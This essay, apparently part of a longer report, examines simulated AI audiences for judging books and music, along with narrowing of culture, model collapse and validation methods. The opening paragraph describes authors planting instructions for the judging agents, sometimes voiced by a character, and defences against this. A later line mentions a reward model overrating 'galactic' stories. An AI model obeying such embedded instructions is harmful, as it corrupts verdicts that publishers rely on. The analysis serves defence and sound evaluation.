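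The publisher can photograph each page and convert the picture back into text, which removes anything a person couldn't see. It can also instruct the agents to treat everything in the manuscript as material to judge. Converting the pages introduces occasional errors, and the author may get around it by having a character speak the instruction meant for the agents. A filter strict enough to catch that would probably also flag honest novels in which somebody gives orders to a robot. The publisher can run the panel again without each doubtful passage and have an editor look at any whose removal lowers the score sharply.

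An author can also raise her score without hidden text by submitting many versions and keeping the one that scores highest. Suppose small changes of wording move a novel's simulated rating up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 stars, without affecting its real appeal. If she submits 100 versions, she can expect to gain about half a star. The publisher can limit the number of submissions, or make the final decision with a second panel that runs on a different model and that authors can't consult. But a limit deprives honest authors of useful feedback, and a second panel costs money and may share some of the first one's errors.

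In a simulated society, a producer can also manufacture early approval, because agents tend to follow the choices of those before them. If a record label starts its simulation from real play counts, a band's manager can buy a few thousand fake plays beforehand. If the label lets producers choose which agents hear a song first, the manager will pick the ones that like everything. To counter this, the label can draw the first listeners at random in every run, discard plays from suspicious accounts, and compare the results with runs in which the counts are hidden. These checks take more runs, and discarding suspicious plays will remove some real fans. A song that does well only when agents can see the counts may have had fake plays, or it may be the kind that spreads by word of mouth, so the comparison alone can't prove cheating.

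The company selling the simulation can also cheat by choosing which of its tests to publish. Suppose a simulation guesses at random which of two advertisements did better, and the company tests it on 20 sets of 50 pairs. Its average accuracy will be close to 50%, but its best set will be about 63% by luck, and the company can put that figure on its website. The figure is accurate for that set, and the staff may sincerely believe that the other 19 sets were unsuitable.

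A customer can ask the company for the results of every test, but has to trust that it has left none out. The customer is safer if the company registers each test publicly before running it, or if an outsider holds the real results until the company has submitted its predictions. Registration takes little effort, though it reveals which products clients are testing. An outside test is slower, and someone has to supply results that the company has never seen.

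## What would happen to culture if simulated audiences chose what gets made?

A record label that picks songs with a flawed simulated audience will lose sales to labels that pick better. But if every label relies on much the same simulated audience, listeners can't switch to anything better, and the flaws begin to shape what music exists. The feared loop has four steps:

1. Simulated listeners favour certain songs, such as slow ballads.
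2. Labels release more of those songs and fewer of the rest.
3. People hear mostly ballads, get used to them and write more of them.
4. Developers train new language models on the resulting lyrics and reviews, so the next simulated listeners favour ballads even more.

Nobody seems to have observed the whole loop. Researchers have studied the steps separately, mostly in other uses of AI.

| Step | Observed | Inferred |
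|---|---|---|
| Agents favour certain works | Agents with no information about a person choose more popular films, books and podcasts than people do | Producers' simulated audiences would do the same |
| Producers make more of them | AI help with writing makes stories and petitions more alike | Producers would follow a simulated audience's verdicts |
| People adapt | People pick up words from chatbots | Their taste in songs and stories would shift too |
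| New models learn from the result | Models trained repeatedly on model output lose variety | Models trained on real culture would narrow in the same way |

In most of these studies, the agents or people worked alone, so almost none of the evidence concerns simulated societies.

### How much variety one round removes

Suppose songs vary in slowness along a bell curve with a variance of 1. The simulated audience's scores have a correlation of r with slowness, and labels release the half of the songs with the highest scores. The top half of a bell curve has only 36.3% of the variance of the whole (1 − 2 ÷ π). The part of the variation in slowness that goes with the score, r², therefore shrinks to 36.3% of its size, and the rest stays as it was:

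variance left = 0.363r² + (1 − r²) = 1 − 0.637r²

If r = 0.8, 59% of the variance is left and the average song becomes slower by 0.64 standard deviations. If r = 0.3, 94% of the variance is left and the average song becomes slower by 0.24 standard deviations.

If labels then copy only the songs they released, and the scores stay as noisy as before, about 40% of the original variance remains after the second round and 29% after the third. These figures assume that r starts at 0.8 and that each new batch of songs follows a bell curve. Each round removes a smaller share than the last, because the same amount of noise makes the scores less reliable when the songs are more alike.

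The formula applies equally to a human editor. Not all lost variance harms culture. If the selected trait is singing in tune, few listeners will miss the bottom half. Selection does harm when listeners disagree about the trait, or when only the simulated audience cares about it.

### What puts variety back

Songs written without the simulation slow the narrowing. If half of next year's songs come from musicians who ignore the simulation and write as they always did, the variance after one round is 90% of the original instead of 59%. Musicians who copy also change what they copy. If these changes are random from song to song, with a variance of 0.41, variety returns to its original level. But the average song still gets slower every round, so anyone who measured only variety would miss the drift.

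A second simulated audience helps preserve variety only if its taste differs from the first's. If half the labels use an audience that likes slow songs and half use one that likes fast songs just as strongly, all of the original variance in tempo remains. If the second audience doesn't care about tempo, 90% remains, and if it has the same taste as the first, only 59% does.

Using models from different companies may not provide that difference. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty labs to answer 96 prompts in one word, up to eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked for any word at all. Even models that avoided the most common answer mostly agreed on the second most common. For example, "mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. One-word answers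 aren't judgements of songs, but this agreement is a reason to check whether a second model's taste differs from the first's before counting it as a second opinion.

Simulated societies could add variety by accident. If each label runs its own simulation and chance partly decides the hits, as it did in Music Lab, the labels will release different songs, whereas a panel would give them all much the same ranking.

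Competition also helps. Suppose 70% of listeners want ballads, 30% want dance music, and ten labels all release ballads. Each label gets 7% of listeners, while the first to switch to dance music gets 30%. But a panel that rates songs one at a time won't reveal this opportunity, because 70% of its listeners will approve of each new ballad however many are already out. To find it, the label has to ask the panel's listeners what they can't get elsewhere, and the panel has to include dance fans whose taste hasn't merged with everyone else's through persona collapse.

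### Do agents choose the popular option?

The most direct evidence on the first step comes from agents that choose on a person's behalf. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose between pairs of Facebook pages for 1,000 users, each of whom already followed both pages in their pairs. A generic agent, which knew nothing about the user, chose pages that were 0.21 standard deviations more popular than random picks would have been. The difference was only 0.08 for a personalised agent, which had a description of the user and ten other pages they followed.

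A random pick is a poor stand-in for a person's choice, because a person might also have chosen the more popular page. The second study instead compares agents' choices with people's own. In it, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, books and podcasts, and agents chose the same number for them. The generic agent's choices were 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than the person's own. But the personalised agent, which had a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, made choices 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than the person's. So agents don't always favour popular items, and a good description of each person may prevent that preference.

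But the items a personalised agent chose for a person appealed to a narrower range of personalities than the items that person chose, while the generic agent's choices appealed to a wider range. People with unusual taste generally didn't get more unusual choices from their agents unless the agents had seen what they chose from the same catalogue. A label using a panel of such agents could therefore misjudge who likes what, even if the panel looked varied.

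### Are models really narrower than people?

The best-known claim that AI models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each, and compared the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers to each other. Their metaphors about time, for example, seemed to form two clusters, one comparing it to a river and the other to a weaver.

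Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the 0.8 threshold is too easy to exceed. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs still exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that about 61% of all pairs of answers to the same prompt did so. Some convergence therefore remains, but less than their comparison suggested.

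They also found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. In their own sample from 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers compared time to a river. Asking the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, averaged over twelve topics, but didn't reliably increase the number of different ideas.

The original study didn't compare the models' answers with people's, and people have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. Parikh's census avoids both problems by matching single words exactly and using existing records of how people answer. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. This is good evidence that models give less varied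 answers than people when naming trees and vegetables, but weaker evidence about songs.

### What happens when writers get help

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some wrote unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, and others could ask for up to five. Readers rated the stories by writers offered five ideas 8.1% more novel than those by unaided writers, and 9.0% more useful, which mostly meant more publishable. But stories by writers with access to AI ideas were more alike, by under one point on a similarity scale from 0 to 100, or about a tenth of the range among unaided stories.

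Each writer had a reason to accept the help even though it made the collection less varied. A record label that used simulated audiences to choose its music would face the same incentive. The effect was small, however, and came from a single use of the tool. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes work by Moon, Green and Kushlev that found a larger difference between essays written entirely by people and essays written entirely by GPT-4. Each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to the collection as a GPT-4 essay did.

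The petition site Change.org offered an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it did in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared how petitions changed in those three countries with how they changed in Australia. With the tool, the average similarity between petitions rose by 23%, and the median petition grew from 110 words to about 164. Independent raters judged the petitions better written and more persuasive, but the petitions attracted no more signatures or comments from the public.

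The petitions had become more like earlier successful ones in length, vocabulary and reading level, so a simulated audience trained on the site's records would probably have wrongly given them higher scores. Perhaps good prose had been a sign of a committed organiser until anyone could get it from a tool.

Text length may explain part of the 23%. Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, withdrew an earlier finding that conservative Reddit users began to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. Comment length had affected the similarity measure, and the effect disappeared when Liu compared comments of similar length. Doshi and Hauser's result is less open to this objection because all their writers had to write eight sentences.

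AI does not always reduce variety. In the story networks of Shiiku and colleagues, people and GPT-4o together produced more varied stories than either did alone. Each person wrote only once, so new people kept bringing in their own ideas, much like the musicians who never consult the simulation.

### Whether people and models adapt

People pick up habits from language models, at least in vocabulary. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, the players described new pictures. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

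The researchers also measured how often speakers in unscripted podcasts used "delve", a word that early ChatGPT used often. In science and technology podcasts, its use rose to about 44% above the level predicted from words with a similar history. It later fell to 15% below that level, around the time a new model became free and the word became known as a sign of AI writing. Other words that ChatGPT used often, such as "meticulous", stayed common. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) adds that models may have amplified words already growing in popularity.

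The fall matters for the loop because people may turn against a style once they associate it with machines. Listeners could also tire of ballads selected by simulation, but they would need something else to turn to. In Matz and colleagues' second study, having ChatGPT sort the catalogue hardly changed what people chose, but every film remained available. If a simulation decided which films got made, the rejected films would not exist for people to choose.

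The laboratory evidence for the last step is strong. Model collapse is the loss of variety and quality when developers train each generation of models on the previous generation's output. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes an early stage, when rare cases disappear, from a late stage, when the output becomes narrow throughout. In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, Wang (2026) trained successive generations of GPT-2, a small, old model, in this way, and the share of distinct word pairs in the text they produced fell from 0.68 to 0.38. Training on several models' output helped modestly when all the training text was synthetic, but not when half of it was real.

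In practice, however, training data still includes older human works. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), adding synthetic data to human data instead of replacing the human data can reduce collapse. But new material already contains a good deal of model-written text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in the medical database PubMed.

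Models may also be slow to learn from unusual works. Fortier and colleagues had to include "time is a sandwich" five to seven times before a model adopted it. In the feared loop, a simulated audience would also have selected the new works. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites a proof that retraining on selected outputs moves a model towards human preferences if the selection is reliable. The proof doesn't cover selection by an unreliable simulated audience.

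### The case for cheap tests

The opposing argument is that culture already has gatekeepers, and that many works are never considered because testing them costs too much. Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 manuscripts, of which 100 would delight a small group of readers its editors know little about. If it can afford to test only 100 manuscripts on real readers and picks them at random, it will find about one that would delight this group.

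Suppose a simulated audience flags half of those 100 manuscripts and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. The publisher gets 50 good ones and 495 false alarms, so testing 100 of the flagged manuscripts will find about nine good ones. Even a fairly inaccurate simulation is very useful here. But if it flags only 2% of the manuscripts the group would love, and just as many false alarms, the same test will find 0.4 on average, fewer than picking at random.

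The argument therefore works only if the agents predict a few devoted fans more often for works that really have them than for works that don't. The publisher also has to search for such fans instead of ranking manuscripts by average score, and let real readers make the final choice. Small publishers need access to the simulation, and the finished books need a way to reach their readers.

The first requirement is the most doubtful. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that model judges tracked the average rating much less closely when people disagreed. Part of the drop may be statistical, since answers that divide people tend to have middling averages, which are hard to rank. But books with a small, devoted readership also divide people, so the result is still a bad sign.

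The effect on variety also depends heavily on whom the simulation replaces. Suppose a town has only one radio programmer, and his song choices correlate at 0.9 with his favourite trait. Then 48% of the variance in that trait survives. Replacing him with a simulation whose choices correlate at 0.5 leaves 84%, so the town's music becomes more varied. If the same simulation replaces ten programmers with different tastes, the town's music may well become less varied.

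### Older filters

Audience tests have filtered culture before. Radio stations test songs by playing people a short excerpt and asking whether they like it or are tired of it. A song that takes two minutes to become interesting does badly in such a test. Test screenings favour films that please a particular crowd on one evening. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hollywood relied on a single research company, so many studios already shared a filter.

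These tests at least used people, who get bored, change with the times and disagree for reasons of their own. Cost also limited how often the tests could be run. A studio could screen a film a few times near the end of production, but a simulated audience can judge every draft of every scene. Automated revision could cause as much narrowing in a few months as a radio format went through in ten years.

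Recommendation algorithms are closer in scale. They too can narrow what people see, and *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) describes how matching people's preferences too closely creates filter bubbles. But a recommender is trained on real clicks, and a song it rarely recommends stays in the catalogue, where a film director may find it years later. If a simulated audience rejects a song before anyone records it, the label never finds out whether people would have liked it. A label could reduce this problem by recording a few rejected songs each year, though most would probably lose money.

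### Which artists and audiences gain or lose

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories by the writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test became up to 22.6% more enjoyable with five AI ideas, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. Feedback from a simulated audience might help beginners in a similar way, and someone writing songs without industry contacts would gain more from a cheap test than a songwriter who can call a producer.

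Established artists with a distinctive style could lose out, because simulated listeners may mark them down for being unusual and less skilled competitors would catch up on polish. On Change.org, polish no longer seemed to give a petition any advantage, so even those competitors' gains may fade once everyone has the same help.

Models can misrepresent minority audiences in two opposite ways, which Dhingra calls erasure and stereotyping. They disproportionately produce members of the majority when a prompt doesn't specify who someone is, and they tend to rely on a narrow set of associations when it specifies a minority identity. A publisher that asks for "typical readers" may therefore get no deaf readers, and one that asks for deaf readers may get agents who want only books about deafness. A deaf novelist's spy thriller would do badly with both panels.

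Models' training data also covers Western countries better than others, and includes less text in many smaller languages and dialects. So models are often worst at simulating the audiences that commercial research has neglected because they are expensive to reach. A publisher could simulate a thousand such readers for very little money, but it would probably learn more by putting the same effort into recruiting twenty real ones.

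## How should a simulated audience be validated before anyone relies on it?

Simulated readers can help a publisher find books with a few devoted fans only if they pick out such books more often than random guessing would. The publisher can test this by having them forecast how some real books will do and comparing the forecasts with what happens. The hard part is designing the comparison so that a useless simulation would fail it.

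### Before the forecast

The publisher should first write down the decision it wants help with and the outcome that would show whether the decision was right. To choose between two openings for its crime novel, for example, it might use the share of people who buy the book after reading a free sample. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies of simulated societies and found that researchers often checked something other than the outcome they were studying. For example, showing that agents' posts sound human does little to validate a study of how a feed affects sharing.

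A good score on a general benchmark can't replace this test. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues call for standardised tests because researchers currently use bespoke ones whose results can't be compared. Standardised tests would help the publisher choose a model, but the best model overall may still be poor at judging thrillers.

The test should use works released after the model's training data ended, because that data may include how well earlier works were received. Few such works exist for a new model. Testing an older model makes more works available, but the result applies only to that model. The publisher can also use private results, such as an unpublished test of two covers.

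Checking whether a model has memorised the test material helps only a little. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the first four words of 300 Upworthy headlines, and its completions shared few words with the originals. But a model that can't quote a novel can still have learned from its training data that the novel was a bestseller.

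The number of works tested also matters. Random guessing will pick the better seller in at least 13 of 20 pairs of books about 13% of the time, so 65% accuracy on 20 pairs is weak evidence that a simulation does better than chance. Random guessing would almost never reach 65% on 200 pairs. Few publishers release that many comparable books in a year, but they may have hundreds of blurbs or advertisements to test, if they plan to use the simulation to choose between those.

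### Fixing the forecast

The publisher should save dated forecasts before any results arrive. It should also record the model version, the prompts, the personas, the number of runs, and how it will handle ties and missing answers. In *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, Maiorano froze his procedure before collecting ratings, but a content filter then blocked a prompt and stopped the run. He counted the blocked answer as missing instead of rewording the prompt, and he documented the change. He still doesn't call his study a held-out test, because he had already examined the headlines' click results.

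Even the way a user connects to a model can change the answers. When Jung and An put the same questions to the same model through its programming interface and through a command-line program, only 64% to 79% of the answers matched. A supplier's accuracy figure may therefore not apply to a customer who connects to the same model in a different way.

Jung and An also show why the standard for success should be set in advance. They had registered a requirement that their new training method beat the best existing one. The new method picked the right headline in 87.4% of pairs, and the existing one in 86.5%. Because that difference could be due to chance, they reported that the new method had missed the standard. Without the registration, they could easily have presented 87.4% as a new record.

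### What the simulation has to beat

The publisher should compare the simulation's forecasts with those from three alternatives on the same works: a generic prompt with no personas, a simple text classifier trained on past results, and its own editors, who must not see the simulation's forecasts. The personas add nothing if the generic prompt does as well as the simulation, and the publisher doesn't need a language model if the classifier does as well.

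Classifiers can be hard to beat. A classifier that uses only the words and two-word phrases in a headline was right on 69.4% of Jung and An's pairs, close to the 72.1% Claude Opus 5.5 scored when prompted. Jung and An also cite work by Bojić and colleagues in which agents with personas predicted reactions to social media posts less accurately than a classifier of this kind.

Experts may be easier to beat, as they often were in the forecasts of social science experiments that *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* describes. But choosing covers wasn't those experts' job, so the publisher needs to test its own editors.

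Small differences in accuracy between competitors mean little. Suppose the simulation is right on 65 of 100 pairs and an editor on 60. If both were right on 50 pairs and both wrong on 25, the comparison depends on the other 25, where the simulation was right on 15 and the editor on 10. Two equally good judges would split those 25 pairs at least that unevenly about 42% of the time.

### The human ceiling

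People's own inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict them. This limit is the human ceiling, and the right way to measure it depends on the forecast:

| Forecast | Human ceiling |
|---|---|
| One reader's rating | How well her rating matches the one she gives two weeks later |
| A group's average rating | How well the average of a second, equally large group matches it |
| The winner of a live test | How often a repeat of the test has the same winner |
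| The hits in a society | How well one group's hits match those of another group with the same choices |

Researchers often divide the simulation's score by the ceiling, which gives it credit for what a trivial method could achieve. A fairer measure is:

share of the possible improvement = (score − simple baseline) ÷ (ceiling − simple baseline)

The agents built from interviews with 1,052 Americans were 69.4% accurate, compared with 79.5% for the people themselves and 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer. The agents were therefore 87% as accurate as the people, but they achieved only half of the possible improvement over guessing, (69.4 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3). A record label deciding whether to pay for interviews should look at the lower figure.

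A careless survey makes a simulation look better. If people click through the questions without reading them, their second answers won't match their first. This lowers the ceiling the simulation is scored against, so even a poor simulation will come close to it. The publisher should always ask for the raw score as well.

### Groups as well as averages

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviews 21 simulation studies. Most compared the agents' average with people's, and fewer compared how much each group varied. Those that did typically found less variety among the agents. A publisher looking for devoted fans needs to compare the whole spread of the agents' ratings with people's, and to check that the simulated fans resemble the kinds of real readers who love the book.

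A sample of 100 people can't reliably validate the simulation for every group. If they fall into ten groups of ten and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, each group's average has a standard error of 0.38 stars, so a half-star error in the simulation could easily go unnoticed. It is better to choose two or three important groups beforehand and recruit enough people from each.

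### Parallel worlds

A simulated society needs further checks because chance partly decides which works become hits. Suppose the publisher runs the simulation 100 times for each of 50 new books, uses earlier books to convert simulated readers into sales, and notes the range that covers the middle 80 runs. About 40 of the 50 real sales figures should fall inside their ranges. If only 25 do, the ranges are too narrow or too far from the real figures. If all 50 do, the ranges are probably too wide. The publisher should also produce forecasts by polling the same agents separately, as a panel, since there is no reason to let them interact if that doesn't improve the forecasts.

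The publisher should then vary details that should not matter, such as the wording of the prompts or the order in which agents act. If reordering the agents changes which book usually wins, the result depends more on the order than on the books. Li and Tao (2026) recommend such checks in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*. They also recommend changing what agents can see, which should shift the results in a stable and sensible direction.

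These checks can be expensive. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a run in which 100 agents each have ten short interactions in each of 100 steps would cost 5 dollars with OpenAI's cheapest model and 100 dollars with a more capable one, at June 2025 prices. Testing ten values of each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs and would cost 5,000 or 100,000 dollars, depending on the model. (They give half a million for the more capable model, but that doesn't match their price per run.) This may be why most of the studies they reviewed relied on a single run.

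### After any optimisation

Testing a simulation on ordinary books doesn't show that it will be accurate for a book revised to raise its simulated score. The reward model that came to give higher scores to "galactic" stories had passed such a test. The publisher should have new readers compare the original and revised drafts without knowing which is which. If the simulation predicts a gain of 0.8 stars and the readers report 0.1, there is no point in revising the book further to raise its simulated score.

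The simulation can also be tuned too closely to past results. If the publisher keeps changing the prompts until the forecasts match last year's sales, it needs to test the final prompts on a new set of books to find out whether the changes helped.

### Why believable agents and matched history are weak evidence

In 15 of the 35 studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, the only validation was that a person, or sometimes another language model, judged that the results looked right. But a simulated nurse can explain convincingly why she would buy a thriller that real nurses ignore. Li and Tao point out that many different ways of making a decision can produce equally plausible text.

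Commercial checks can be just as loose. In Digiday's *Why agencies are taking a hybrid approach to synthetic audience research*, an executive at the agency Crowley Webb describes validating its synthetic personas. She says the agency combined some human feedback with social media data and a consumer database, and the results were almost identical to those of its traditional research. This compares two descriptions of customers, with no mention of what the customers then did. She also credits the personas with getting the price right for a client that had not yet opened.

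Matching past data is better evidence that a simulation is valid than having agents that sound human, but a builder with enough settings to adjust can match almost any past event. The model's training data may also include accounts of the event, a risk that Larooij and Törnberg consider serious when the test is only whether a simulation reproduces well-known social patterns.

A simulated audience can also match real people and still not help with the next decision. Li and Ji (2026) report in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* that matching people's attitudes doesn't ensure that a model correctly predicts how an intervention will change them. The groups whose attitudes the model matched best weren't always those whose reactions it predicted best. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* warns that models applied outside the setting they were trained on can even reverse true relationships,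 and that standard validation misses this. A publisher that has tested its simulated audience only on thrillers should therefore be wary of its forecast for a book of poems.

### Correcting the simulation with 100 people

A small human sample can correct a simulation as well as test it. Suppose 10,000 simulated readers give a novel an average of 4.1 stars. The publisher recruits 100 people at random from the intended audience, builds a simulated counterpart for each in the same way as the others, and collects both sets of ratings. The counterparts rate the novel 0.5 stars higher on average than the people do. Then:

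corrected average = simulated average − average gap = 4.1 − 0.5 = 3.6

The publisher could simply use the average rating of the 100 people, but the corrected figure may be more precise. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.12. If the gaps between people and their counterparts have a standard deviation of 1.0, the average gap has a standard error of 0.10, and the 10,000 simulated ratings add very little to that. The 100 people therefore do the work of about 144:

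equivalent number of people = 100 × (1.2 ÷ 1.0)² = 144

So the simulation spares the publisher from recruiting 44 more readers. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 1.5, the result would be 64, and the publisher would do better to ignore the simulation.

It can avoid that loss by giving the simulated ratings less weight when they track individuals poorly. If r is the correlation between people's ratings and those of their simulated counterparts, the best weight makes 100 people as informative as 100 ÷ (1 − r²) people, which is 110 if r = 0.3 and 278 if r = 0.8. A panel whose members all answer alike has an r near 0, so it adds almost nothing.

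*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this approach statistical calibration and stresses that the gain in precision depends on how good the model's predictions are. *Validating language models as study participants* contrasts it with improving the prompts or the model until simulated and real answers seem interchangeable. Such tuning is useful for exploring ideas but gives no formal guarantee about the result.

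### When a correction applies to new works

The 0.5-star correction is valid only for that one novel. The publisher wants to learn from past novels how simulated scores relate to real ones, and then correct a new novel's simulated score without recruiting anyone. Persson and colleagues at Spotify set out two conditions under which this method gives the true effect of a change, such as a new opening.

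One condition, called surrogacy, is that anything about the change that affects people must also affect the simulated response, because a correction can only use differences that appear in that response. For instance, if agents read only lyrics, the acoustic and dance versions of a song get the same score, and no correction can separate them.

The other condition is comparability, meaning a given simulated score must correspond to the same real outcome for new works as for old ones. If a score of 4 corresponded to strong sales when thrillers were fashionable, it must still do so next year.

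Persson and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini's predictions, and ways of correcting them, on 417 Upworthy tests in which one of two headlines was a question. Questions lowered the real click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The model predicted each headline's click rate ten times, and its predictions showed a drop of only 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. Corrections learned from other tests raised the estimated drop to 0.056 points with a linear method and to 0.072 and 0.079 points with two methods that were more flexible.

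The flexible corrections recover only 62% and 68% of the effect. The researchers conclude that these corrections close the gap, but only because the remaining difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The uncertainty is so large that the true shortfall could be zero or most of the effect. The corrections also drew on more than 3,600 tests, typically with over 3,000 views per headline, far more data than most publishers have. All of this evidence concerns a single model making predictions, with no interaction between agents.

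Asking the model several times did help. When a linear correction relies on noisy scores, it shrinks the estimated effect:

share of the effect recovered = signal ÷ (signal + noise ÷ number of answers)

If the variance of the noise in one answer is twice that of the signal, one answer per headline recovers 33% of the effect, five recover 71% and ten 83%. These figures apply only if the model's average answer contains the right information.

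The publisher can check past results for violations of surrogacy, but finding none doesn't prove that the condition will hold for a new kind of change. Persson and colleagues also derive a limit on the error when old and new data differ. For Upworthy, the limit is about 330 percentage points, which is uninformative because two click rates can't differ by more than 100. They conclude that tests on people are correct by design, but that tests on models depend on assumptions that are hardest to justify where simulation would be most useful.

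Graeber and Roth's review of over 100 simulation studies found that effect sizes and distributions were less reliable than the direction of effects. According to Jung and An, the review also discusses correcting simulations with human data from settings close to the target.

### The dispute over simulated societies

Larooij and Törnberg doubt that validation problems will disappear as models improve. Older simulations with hand-written rules were at least simple enough for researchers to see why something happened. A society of language models is too complicated for that and, so far, too poorly tested to count as evidence about real people. They think it is useful for trying out ideas at an early stage. Their review covers papers found by March 2025, which one person classified. It excludes panels, some of which researchers have tested much more thoroughly.

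Anthis and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They accept that models have trouble with diversity, bias, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), alienness (behaving in unhumanlike ways) and generalisation to new situations. But they consider all five problems tractable and suggest research directions for each.

Li and Tao reply that better agents would not be enough, because outcomes also depend on what a platform shows people, who acts when, and who knows what at the start. Music Lab strongly supports this claim. Its participants were real people, yet the songs' popularity became much more unequal when the site changed from a shuffled grid to a ranked list. Even a perfect simulation of each listener would therefore give the wrong forecast if the builder got the page layout wrong.

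Some researchers worry that writing all this down would bring back the rigid rules that language models were supposed to replace. Li and Tao answer that leaving the rules out only hides the assumptions in prompts and program code. This seems right. If the rules were written down, a record label could check whether they match the streaming service it uses.

Anthis and colleagues could still be right about forecasting. A record label that only wants to know which of two songs will do better doesn't need to know why, as long as the forecasts stay accurate. The reasons matter when the new song or the service differs from those in the test, because past accuracy is then a poor guide.

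### How much evidence each use needs

Screening drafts needs the least evidence, because people still judge the drafts that pass. The simulation should find good drafts more often than random picking and a generic prompt do. The publisher should also have people read a random sample of the rejects to learn whether the simulation is missing good drafts. Li and colleagues recommend simulation for this early stage. When they added news to agents' feeds, the effect was in the same direction as in a study of people and of similar size relative to the amount added. However, the study of people measured how much news they watched, while the simulation measured how agents reacted to posts, so the comparison supports using the simulation to make a shortlist but not a final choice.

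To choose a release, a label needs forecasts of new songs that beat its own staff and a simple classifier, and it should play the finalists to real listeners. Persson and colleagues suggest choosing the size of the human sample by adding its cost to the expected cost of a wrong decision. Suppose releasing the wrong song costs 20,000 dollars and listeners cost 10 dollars each:

| Listeners | Chance of a wrong choice | Cost of listeners | Expected total cost |
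|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 dollars | 7,000 dollars |
| 100 | 25% | 1,000 dollars | 6,000 dollars |
| 500 | 20% | 5,000 dollars | 9,000 dollars |

With these invented figures, it is worth paying for 100 listeners but not 500. Buyers also seem to prefer some mixture. Crowley Webb's clients all choose research that combines synthetic personas with real people, according to the executive interviewed by Digiday, who would find a fully synthetic version hard to sell.

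Using a simulated audience to train a model requires the most evidence, because training reinforces whatever the simulation overrates and keeps producing works unlike those in any earlier test. A developer should regularly have people compare new outputs with older ones, without knowing which are which, and stop training if simulated scores rise but people don't prefer the newer outputs. The training must not involve these people or the final test works. A developer who can't afford these comparisons can still use the simulation to choose among a few drafts.
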